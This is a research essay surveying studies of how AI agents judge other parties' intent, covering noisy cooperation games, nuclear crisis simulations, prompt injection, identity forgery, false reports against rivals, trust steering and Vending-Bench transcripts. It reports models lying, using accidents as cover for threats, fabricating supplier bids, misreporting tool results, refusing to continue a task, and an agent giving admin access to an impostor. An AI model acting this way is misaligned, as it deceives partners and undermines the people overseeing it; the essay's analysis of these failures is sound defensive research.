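Contrite tit-for-tat makes amends by accepting punishment, but language models can also explain themselves. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether explaining helps, using Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Two copies played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program flipped each intended move with a probability of 10%. The prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action, but not the rate.

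In one version of the game, each player could send its opponent a one-sentence message every round, and in the other, the players could not communicate. Some agents received a neutral prompt. Others received a benevolent prompt, which told them to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and to defend their score against exploitation. A deceptive prompt told the agent to care more about its own payoff and allowed it to mislead its opponent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran 15 games of each version for each pairing.

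Messages made neutral agents more likely to return to cooperation after a round in which both players had defected. The probability was 0.09 without messages (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.22 with them (0.18 to 0.27). Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared the agents' moves with a library of known strategies. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as one that punishes each defection twice, while with messages they resembled more forgiving versions.

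Two of the games show how this could happen. In a game without messages, one neutral agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each player then retaliated while the other was trying to cooperate, and by round 20 both were defecting, which they did until the end. In a game with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped both could cooperate afterward, and in round 18 both did.

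Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret that message as a sign that the recent defections were accidental. But the player who sent it announced a defection and did not claim that anything had gone wrong. The message seems to have helped by giving the players a moment at which to stop defecting, whoever was to blame. The two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in the earlier calculation have no such moment, because each offers peace in a week when the other is retaliating.

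Most of the defections in this experiment were deliberate. Even the benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them. With a 10% chance of a flip, Bayes' rule implies that only about 4% or 5% of a benevolent agent's defections were accidental. The rise from 0.09 to 0.22 therefore mainly measures how well agents escape from deliberate feuds. It does not show that they became better at recognising accidents.

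The prompt also gave the agents a reason to be strict by telling them that the game had only a 70% chance of continuing after each round. The safe forgiveness rate of one third, calculated earlier for these payoffs, assumes that the next round matters as much as the current one. With a 70% chance of another round, the safe rate falls to about 5%. An agent that expected a long relationship might have forgiven more.

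In the printed prompts, the history listed the moves as executed, in the form "You chose Defect", without marking the ones that the program had flipped. An agent whose cooperation was flipped to defection could know that it had something to apologise for only by noticing that the record did not match its intention.

### False promises and false excuses

An agent that can explain a real accident can also falsely claim that a deliberate defection was one. The deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, so their promises were almost useless for predicting what they would do. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how much information a message gave about the sender's next move in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. Messages from neutral or benevolent agents gave about half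 a bit, and those from deceptive agents gave 0.02 bits.

Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also describe the 84% as the share of defections that came with a promise, so its exact meaning is uncertain. Their definition of a lie includes passing off a deliberate defection as an accident, but they don't count these lies separately. The experiment therefore shows that deceptive agents had the opportunity to use accidents as an excuse, but not how often they did so.

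Such an excuse would rarely have been true. Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised cooperation, and the program had turned an intended cooperation into a defection in only 25 of them. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell these accidents from broken promises. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random broken promise as more suspicious than a random accident, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

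| What the classifier could see | Score |
|---|---|
| The text of the message | 0.65 |
| The agent's instructions, recent moves and defection rates | 0.76 |
| The model's internal activity as it declared its move | 1.00 |

A partner normally sees only the message and the history of play, which gave weak evidence. The classifier that used the model's internal activity scored perfectly, but it may have detected little more than the word the model was about to write, because Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded that activity as the model stated its intended move, before any flip. Still, the result suggests that A could check B's excuse against a log of what B had decided before anything went wrong, if B's operator kept a trustworthy one.

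Lying lowered an agent's score in the two-player game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that a deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each. The deceiver's partner averaged 1.55. Neutral agents responded to broken promises by defecting, so the deceiver lost the benefits of cooperation too.

The result was different in a game where the victims could not punish one player alone. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round an agent could either harvest apples or clean up pollution that stopped them from growing. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round when the agents could not send messages and 7.13 when they could, while the benevolent agents' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others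 could not punish it by refusing to clean without losing their own apples too. The two manufacturers' situation is closer to the two-player game, because A can withhold castings from B and keep supplying everyone else.

### Accidental escalation in simulated nuclear crises

In another experiment, agents did learn when one of their own actions had gone wrong. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do but was free to do something else.

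Accidents became possible once a side chose a nuclear-level action. The mildest such action was to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The action could then randomly become one to three steps more severe, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, but the opponent saw only the more severe action.

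Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Payne invited the affected model, in its prompt, to consider telling its opponent about the accident, but reports that no model explicitly did so.

Some models instead looked for ways to benefit from accidents. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that an accident its opponent believed to be deliberate could provide cover for an intentional nuclear threat it now proposed to make. GPT-5.2 wrote that its own accident had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini 3 Flash planned to use the same impression of unpredictability to secure its territorial gains. On another occasion, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed concern that an accident might have revealed how reluctant it was to escalate intentionally.

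The rules gave the models little reason to apologise. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players lose when a misunderstanding ends their cooperation, so both can gain from clearing it up. In Payne's game, one side's gain was the other's loss, and a player could benefit from an opponent's fear. Across all 21 games, the models also never made amends by choosing any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models may have stayed silent because of the kind of contest they were in, so their silence may be weak evidence of how a purchasing agent would behave after a lorry broke down.

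### Whether the models mistook accidents for aggression

Payne writes that the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this with the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. The appendices support the claim with two quotations but don't give the number of the 46 accidents that the opponent judged deliberate. They also don't show how often models correctly suspected an accident, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

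In one of the quotations, GPT-5.2 responds to Claude Sonnet 4's accident by noting its opponent's "consistent escalation bias" and unreliable announcements. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash says that Claude Sonnet 4 has gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Both models may have misjudged the accident itself, but their inferences from Claude's record were reasonable. Claude's actions were more aggressive than its announcements in 70% of cases in the middle of the scale and 60% near the top. Even at the highest accident rate, 15%, accidents would explain only about a quarter of these mismatches, so an opponent that assumed each one was deliberate would usually be right.

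The game's record-keeping also pushed the models towards suspicion. Each model saw a list of its opponent's recent announcements and actions. If a nuclear-level action went far beyond the announcement, the program also added it to a longer-lasting list headed "Betrayal Memory (significant past deceptions)". Each model saw only the action its opponent ended up taking after any accident, so a large enough accident would be listed as a deception. A delivery system that filed every late shipment under "fraud" would bias A's judgement of B in a similar way.

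GPT-5.2 also seems to have made the opposite mistake. After Claude Sonnet 4 had repeatedly gone further than it announced, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be unable to "reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne considers Claude's escalation a deliberate strategy. If Payne is right, GPT-5.2 was too charitable in attributing a hostile act partly to a lack of control. GPT-5.2 went on to lose the game decisively. One example can't show how common such mistakes were.

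### Accidents that ended the game

Three of the simulated crises reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately in one, and the accident rule caused the other two. In the first of these, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned it into a full strategic attack. In the second, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident moved the action up three steps to the same result. Both accidents happened on the last turn, so GPT-5.2 couldn't explain and its opponent couldn't respond.

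Payne explains this difference clearly, but some of his results count the action after the accident as though the model had chosen it. His summary table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching strategic nuclear war in 14% of its games, but it did so only by accident, in two games. He also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that level, although it had chosen a less severe action both times. If the table counted only deliberate choices, GPT-5.2's rate would be zero, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's.

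The accidents could also make an action more severe but never milder, and they happened only after a side had reached the nuclear part of the scale. This is a sensible way to study unintended escalation, but the final outcomes overstate how aggressive the models were. Those outcomes are useful for judging how dangerous the whole system is, but judging what the models would choose requires looking at the actions they selected before the accidents.

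### The record was always accurate

Payne planted execution errors, as did Tirapongprasert and colleagues, and the other side always received a correct report of the resulting move. Pal and colleagues stated the previous moves plainly in the prompt, and the misread shipment in the calculation based on their data is hypothetical. These experiments can show how a model judges a defection and what it does next, but they do not measure how often a model misreads what happened. An agent in one of these games receives a line such as "Opponent chose Defect", whereas a purchasing agent has to work out what a supplier did from a carrier's email, a tracking page and the supplier's excuse, any of which it could misread or someone could have forged.

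## Security tests of inputs built to make a harmless agent look hostile

Suppose a third manufacturer, C, wants the bearings contract that Agent B's firm holds. C may be able to make Agent A believe that B cheated, even though C can't make B do so.

### Three ways to frame an agent

C could tamper with what A sees. Suppose A checks deliveries with a camera at its loading dock. C obtains the vision model that processes the pictures, or a similar one, and searches for a printed pattern that makes the model describe intact crates as broken open. C then gets the pattern onto B's crates. The camera works properly, but the vision model writes a false entry in A's files, so the attack corrupts the record. If A's own language model interprets the picture directly, the attack corrupts the interpretation instead.

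Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Around 2020, others trained players in simulated sports that won by moving strangely, such as by collapsing on the ground. This confused a well-trained opponent without anyone tampering with its sensors. These attacks usually took many automated trials, and they led to a wrong label or a lost game. An attacker can now write an ordinary sentence instead, and an agent that is fooled by it can send emails or move money. There is less evidence on how current agents handle doctored images. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused to follow malicious instructions pinned to a corkboard in a picture. But those instructions were readable text, which is a different problem from a subtly altered picture.

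C could also plant text in something A reads while working, such as a tracking tool's output or a document that several firms share. As with any prompt injection, the text enters at the record, and A may obey it as if A's owner had written it. Text telling A to regard B as a fraud changes A's judgement of intent, while text telling A to cancel B's orders changes the response directly, without A needing to form any opinion of B.

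Finally, C could forge a sender's identity, for example by threatening A in B's name or accusing B in the name of A's owner. A reads the words correctly but attributes them to the wrong sender, which is an error of interpretation. Even if A reasons soundly from there, it may punish B.

### How often injections succeed

Researchers have measured injection more than any other route. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

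Developers report that few attacks succeed against models released in the middle of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes, which is the kind C would have to use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

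Other tests give much higher figures, partly because they include weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6%, with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks when an attack was present, 52.6% compared with 75.0%. An agent that resists an injected notice may therefore still mishandle the delivery that the notice concerns.

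A false entry in an agent's long-term memory could do more damage than a single message, because A would read it again every week. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried to plant lasting malicious content in agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents. Attacks on the memory file succeeded in 53% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell in between. Each percentage is based on 30 cases.

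However, the attackers in these tests were not trying to frame another agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the harms that Gray Swan's competition covers as data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments. If an injection can get an agent to send money to a stranger, one could presumably also get it to cancel a supplier's contract, but the success rate might differ. It might be higher because cancelling a contract looks like ordinary business and A may be less suspicious of the request, or lower because A may have a long record of B's good conduct to compare the request with.

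The risk to an innocent agent therefore has to be inferred. Three studies from 2026 come fairly close to testing it, but none planted evidence that one agent had attacked another and then counted how often the supposed victim retaliated.

### The edited constitution

In the first of these, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, memory files and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit it, and later added "holidays" with special rules.

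On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", the rules required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. It also passed the link to other agents without being asked, which could have spread the attack.

Flux had done nothing wrong, and Ash acted against it because of an edited document. But Ash was following an instruction, and nothing suggests that it thought Flux had attacked anyone. The attack didn't depend on Ash judging Flux's intent, so a more careful way of judging intent would not have stopped it.

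In a second attack, the researcher added a table of "banned members" to the constitution, with alleged offences such as violence and privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce the bans. Ash removed the members from the server. This is closer to framing, because the document accused innocent parties and Ash punished them. However, the accused were people rather than agents, and the researcher had also directly asked Ash to act. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether Ash would have removed anyone because of the accusations alone.

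These cases show that such attacks can work, but not how often. In an updated version of their report, Shapira and colleagues write that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and that their setup departed from OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. A purchasing agent can't follow that advice completely, because it has to read messages from other firms.

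### Forged identities

A researcher also impersonated the owner of Ash, one of the same agents, by changing a Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the display name there, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

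Another researcher used this method to spread a false accusation. Posing as Ash's owner, she told Ash that a named person was trying to harm the owner and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash had no evidence beyond the word of someone it took to be its owner, but it emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking her about the message.

Agents can be just as gullible with one another. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it. The models are now old, but the result suggests why a forger might prefer to pose as an agent.

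In one case, a researcher emailed two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They then messaged the owner's Discord account, and the person who replied said they were still the agents' creator. Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, since an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

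A could make this mistake if it received a threat in B's name. If C has taken over B's account, C will answer any message A sends there, so A would need to use some other route to ask B whether it meant the threat. Even the real B might give a misleading reply. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that accept false accusations about their own work and then damage it by trying to correct it. If B reacted this way and apologised for a delay that never happened, that would seem to confirm C's story.

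### False statements from a genuine sender

An open lie may be enough for C, without a hidden instruction or a false name. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what happens when a competitor publishes a false claim about a rival. They asked a coding agent to install one of two software packages, each described by its own publisher. One publisher lied about the other package, for example by writing that its developers had stopped maintaining it. In that example, the agent chose the lying publisher's package, even though the other had been updated fourteen months more recently and had 69 times as many weekly downloads.

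The lie worked in all 72 pairs of packages. It also worked in 50.7% of decisions across thirteen other agents, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%. An ordinary injection test would miss this weakness because the text contains no instructions for the agent. The agent follows its owner's instructions and reasons sensibly from a false premise.

Verifying the sender hardly helped. When the liar's package carried a valid digital signature, the lie still worked in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of its replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference; the agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

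Louck and colleagues propose checking whether the speaker has "standing", meaning the right to make claims about the subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's. The system can check this without finding out whether the claim is true, and in their tests the check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it. In the purchasing case, C would have no standing to report on B's deliveries, but the carrier would. C would then have to forge a notice from the carrier, so the check would work only if A also verified senders.

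This experiment comes closest to the judgement A has to make, because a false claim about an innocent party changed what the agent believed about it. But the party only lost a sale. Nobody accused it of an attack, and the agent had no opportunity to punish it. Choosing another supplier is also a milder step than seizing a deposit, and a cautious agent might want better evidence before seizing one.

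### Why a known retaliator attracts forgeries

Retaliation deters cheating only if potential cheats know about it. But if C also knows that A retaliates, C can work out how much it would gain from a forgery.

A third party gains most from forging a defection when the punishment for defecting is harshest. As an invented example, suppose that C earns 1 point in every week that A or B withholds goods from the other. If A and B both play generous tit-for-tat and forgive a third of defections, one forged defection leads on average to two acts of retaliation, which earn C 2 points. If A instead uses a grim trigger, it withholds goods in every remaining week, so C earns 50 points if fifty weeks remain. Now suppose that C loses 10 points by forging, including the risk of exposure, and that A believes the forgery half the time. Against the generous pair, C would earn 1 point on average, a net loss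 of 9. Against the grim trigger, it would earn 25 on average, a net gain of 15.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) show that language models can discover this incentive without instruction. They placed agents in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the first version of the experiment, a single report permanently removed the accused agent. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting rivals.

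In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate those competitors. The system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as the others. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, since a marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, while a fishing agent benefits most from removing one that really is overfishing.

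Removal was automatic in this experiment, so no agent had to be deceived, just as with the contract that seizes B's deposit as soon as A registers a breach. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each accuser had been and punishing repeated false reports more heavily. Their best system removed good agents at half the rate of the simple one while catching the same share of bad agents.

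Asking several witnesses can help too, but only if most of them are honest. In the simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), agents rated one another, and slanderers gave honest agents the lowest possible score. The system wrongly condemned almost no one when slanderers were a clear minority, but it condemned nearly every honest agent as they approached half of the raters. Li, Wang and colleagues warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that one party can create many identities to make a claim seem independently confirmed, so C might need only a few dozen cheap accounts to defeat this check.

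The possibility of forgery also gives real cheats an excuse. If B sells the promised bearings elsewhere, it can say that someone forged the evidence. This claim becomes more believable as forgeries become more common, so A faces a higher risk of both false alarms and misses.

### Why a low average error rate offers little protection

Suppose A has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary delivery notices. Over 1,000 harmless notices, its risk of making at least one wrongful accusation is 63%, as calculated earlier. If C adds a single forged notice that has a 95% chance of deceiving A, the risk rises to 98%. Making A ten times as accurate on ordinary notices would reduce the risk without the forged notice to 10%, but the risk with it would fall only to 95%. A's accuracy was measured on a sample that did not include C's notice, so it does not limit the damage that notice can do.

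Average success rates from security tests are more relevant, but they can also mislead. A 2% success rate could mean that every attack works 2% of the time, or that two attacks in a hundred work every time. In the second case, C can test the hundred attacks on a copy of the model and send one of the two that work. It can then reuse that message, possibly against other models. In the public competition, attacks that had worked against the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time.

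A low average attack success rate can also hide one very weak channel. *LivePI* (2026) tested injections on a running OpenClaw agent that could use email and group chats. On the benchmark site Wizwand, the page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists an overall success rate of 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest of five models. But the page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for all five. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but an attacker who knew of this result would choose the group chat.

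Claude Opus 5 passed all 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of all attacks, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so without a mathematical guarantee covering every possible input, a test can only show that the attacks someone tried failed. Willison (2026), a software developer, makes this point about a trial in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, a description that fits any agent that can impose an irrevocable punishment.

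### Whether a less trusting agent would be safer

One possible defence is to make A less willing to rely on what it reads. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this inside the model. They began with 2,000 pairs of replies to everyday requests. Both replies in each pair did what the user asked, but only one relied on a claim the model could not check. For example, a user who wanted to overwrite a shared code repository claimed to have already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gave the command that overwrites everything, while the distrustful one gave a version that stops if somebody else has added new work.

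Lasnier and colleagues used these pairs to calculate a pattern of numbers. Adding the pattern to the model's internal activity as it read made its replies more trusting, and subtracting it made them less trusting. The researchers then tested six open-weight models on 944 cases in which a tool's output contained an injected instruction. The table compares the unaltered models with the same models at the lowest trust setting. The refusals come from a separate set of 176 harmless tasks.

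| Model | Injections that succeeded: normal trust | Lowest trust | Harmless tasks refused: normal trust | Lowest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.6% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.9% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 9.7% |

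Lower trust reduced successful injections in all six models, but they all did worse on the harmless tasks. Some models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, also refused more harmless requests. A milder setting kept most of the models' performance but gave less protection. With Qwen3.5-27B, for example, 20.8% of injections still succeeded.

Lasnier and colleagues did not measure whether lower trust raises false alarms. A model could refuse more harmless tasks without accusing more harmless partners. To measure false alarms, someone would have to show the model both honest and dishonest explanations for a late delivery and count how often it judged each sender hostile at each trust setting.

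If A were less trusting, it would be slower to believe C's accusation, which would protect B. But it would also be slower to believe B's true report of a broken lorry, which could turn an accidental delay into a feud.

The effect of A's distrust may depend on which source it distrusts. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust only in the user's messages, the success rate of injections against Qwen3.5-9B rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. They suggest that a model that doubts the user may rely more on tool outputs, which contained the injections. If the same thing happens between suppliers, C could more easily deceive A with a forged tracking entry once A has grown suspicious of B's messages.

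## Transcripts and incident reports of hallucinated and misparsed observations

An agent can also come to suspect an innocent party because it got the facts wrong itself, without an attacker deceiving it or a researcher planting an accident. This happened in the cases below, and the transcripts often show where the mistake began.

### A $2 fee reported to the FBI

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI safety company Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* to test whether a language model could run a simple business for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by emailing suppliers, and another model writes their replies. A sub-agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine. Goods arrive a few days after an order, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage.

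In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived. According to Backlund and Petersson, this usually happened because the order confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were there, although they might come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to put in. Waiting for the arrival email would have prevented this.

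The simulation ends a run if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but Claude then mistook the limit for ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to executives about a "critical system failure" and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept running and charged the account another $2. Claude believed that it no longer had a business to pay for, so it reported the charge to the FBI as "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

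Claude refused when an automatic message told it to continue its mission. It later reported $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack. Those sums add up to its starting balance, so it seems to have counted every fee since the first day as theft, including those it paid while it still thought the business was open.

Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, gave a shorter version in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. He said the agent went ten days without sales, shut down the business, noticed the fee and "felt like it was being scammed". CBS adds that nobody outside the test received the emails. Because this account leaves out the delivery, the agent looks absurdly suspicious of a small charge. But if the business really had closed, repeated charges to its account would have been a fair reason to suspect fraud. Checking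 the storage again that afternoon would have helped Claude more than better judgement about fraud.

### A supplier accused of keeping the money

Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier, Adrian Everett, of taking its money and sending nothing. It had checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and did not check again after they came. It emailed Everett every day, at first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. After 77 days it was demanding $30,926.50, including a $272.50 refund and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. It called Everett's response "deliberately evasive" and told its sub-agent to prepare a court claim and a press campaign. By day 124 it put its losses at $54,520.50. Haiku had kept adding a daily fee to the bill without any new evidence about Everett.

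Other models misread deliveries in the same way without accusing anyone. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for somebody who could fix the problem, and later spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine.

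These transcripts can't show how often a misread delivery leads to an accusation, because Backlund and Petersson report only five runs for each of nine models and print excerpts to illustrate breakdowns without counting the false accusations. The models are also long out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor in which an agent has to tell dishonest suppliers from honest ones whose deliveries are late. But its headline score measures business performance, so it doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

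Some newer models have had different problems in that test. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 did poorly mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and it once paid before receiving an order specification. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A supplier shown one of those bids could not easily tell whether Opus 5 had hallucinated a rival's offer or invented it to get a lower price.

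### How a false observation enters the agent's reasoning

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the agent's instructions, its action history, or its observations. Claude's ten-day rule, for example, contradicted its instructions. When an agent is judging a partner, it also matters how the false belief came to count as evidence against that partner.

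Sometimes an agent reacts to an event that never happened. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with Andon Labs restocking the shelves. Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. If a customer had done so, the shop's records would have shown the bill as unpaid, making an honest customer look like a thief.

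In other cases the event was real, but the agent misread its time or status. Claude mistook an expected arrival for an actual one, then mistook an ordinary fee for an unauthorised charge.

An agent can also treat a missing message as a refusal. Claude told the imaginary executives that it was escalating past the support team because it had tried every channel "without response". The support team did not exist, so nobody had refused to help. Haiku similarly concluded from goods it could not see that a supplier would not send them. Neither transcript contains a clear case of an agent calling silence a refusal, but Agent A could easily do so if a spam filter caught Agent B's explanation for a late delivery.

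Once an error is in the agent's notes or message history, the agent may use it as evidence for the next conclusion. Claude took the fee for a crime because it believed it had closed the business. Claudius later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened, and used it to explain its own odd behaviour to employees. People can also exploit this weakness. Graham told CBS that an employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount.

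Forgetting does not seem to explain these failures. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini more memory, it did worse. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the memory filled up. This fits the idea that old mistakes do harm because the model can still see them, although the experiment did not test that directly.

### How often agents misreport what a tool returned

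Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 measure how often agents invent or misread tool results. Such errors are fairly rare when the tool works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models tools whose results contradicted what the models had probably memorised. Grok 4.3 ignored the result in 1.7% of tasks and added invented data in 0.1%. The figures were 4.4% and 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 5.5% and 1.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The much older Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in 30% of tasks. Every model also failed to call the tool in more than a tenth of tasks. If A made this error, it would judge B without opening the delivery record.

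Agents do much worse when a tool returns only part of the data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the tools of four agents and checked their answers for accuracy in 2,100 runs. The agents confidently gave a false answer in 17.3% of runs. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the fault was a shortened but plausible result, the average rose to 38.3%. In one example, an agent added up half the rows in a table and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. If the table had listed another agent's payments on a $48,750 debt, the first agent would have concluded that the other still owed it $16,750.

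Kaynar and colleagues found that the agents rarely questioned such results. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that got a visible error and retried three or more times gave a false answer in only 7% of runs, mostly because they reported that they could not get the data.

The wording of the tool's reply greatly affects how often a model fabricates. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, and made the tool return an unusable reply every time. The table shows how often the model gave a false answer or a false reason for not answering.

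| What the tool returned | False answer or false reason |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout notice | 0% |
| "OK", but the reply broke off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", but with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with garbled text as the value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

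The overall rate was 14.1%, but it fell to 0.9% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval had worked. Error messages don't prevent every false answer. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested gave false answers in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them permission to open something. These agents had longer tasks and other places to look, which may have given them more material for a wrong answer.

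An empty search result is especially risky for a partner, because an agent can misread "no record found" as "B never shipped". *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 cases in which an agent's search returned no rows. In 41% of them, the agent wrongly reported that nothing matched, and in 28% it did so without any caution. It invented a figure in 12%. Agents tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94 cases, and none of those attempts found the missing data.

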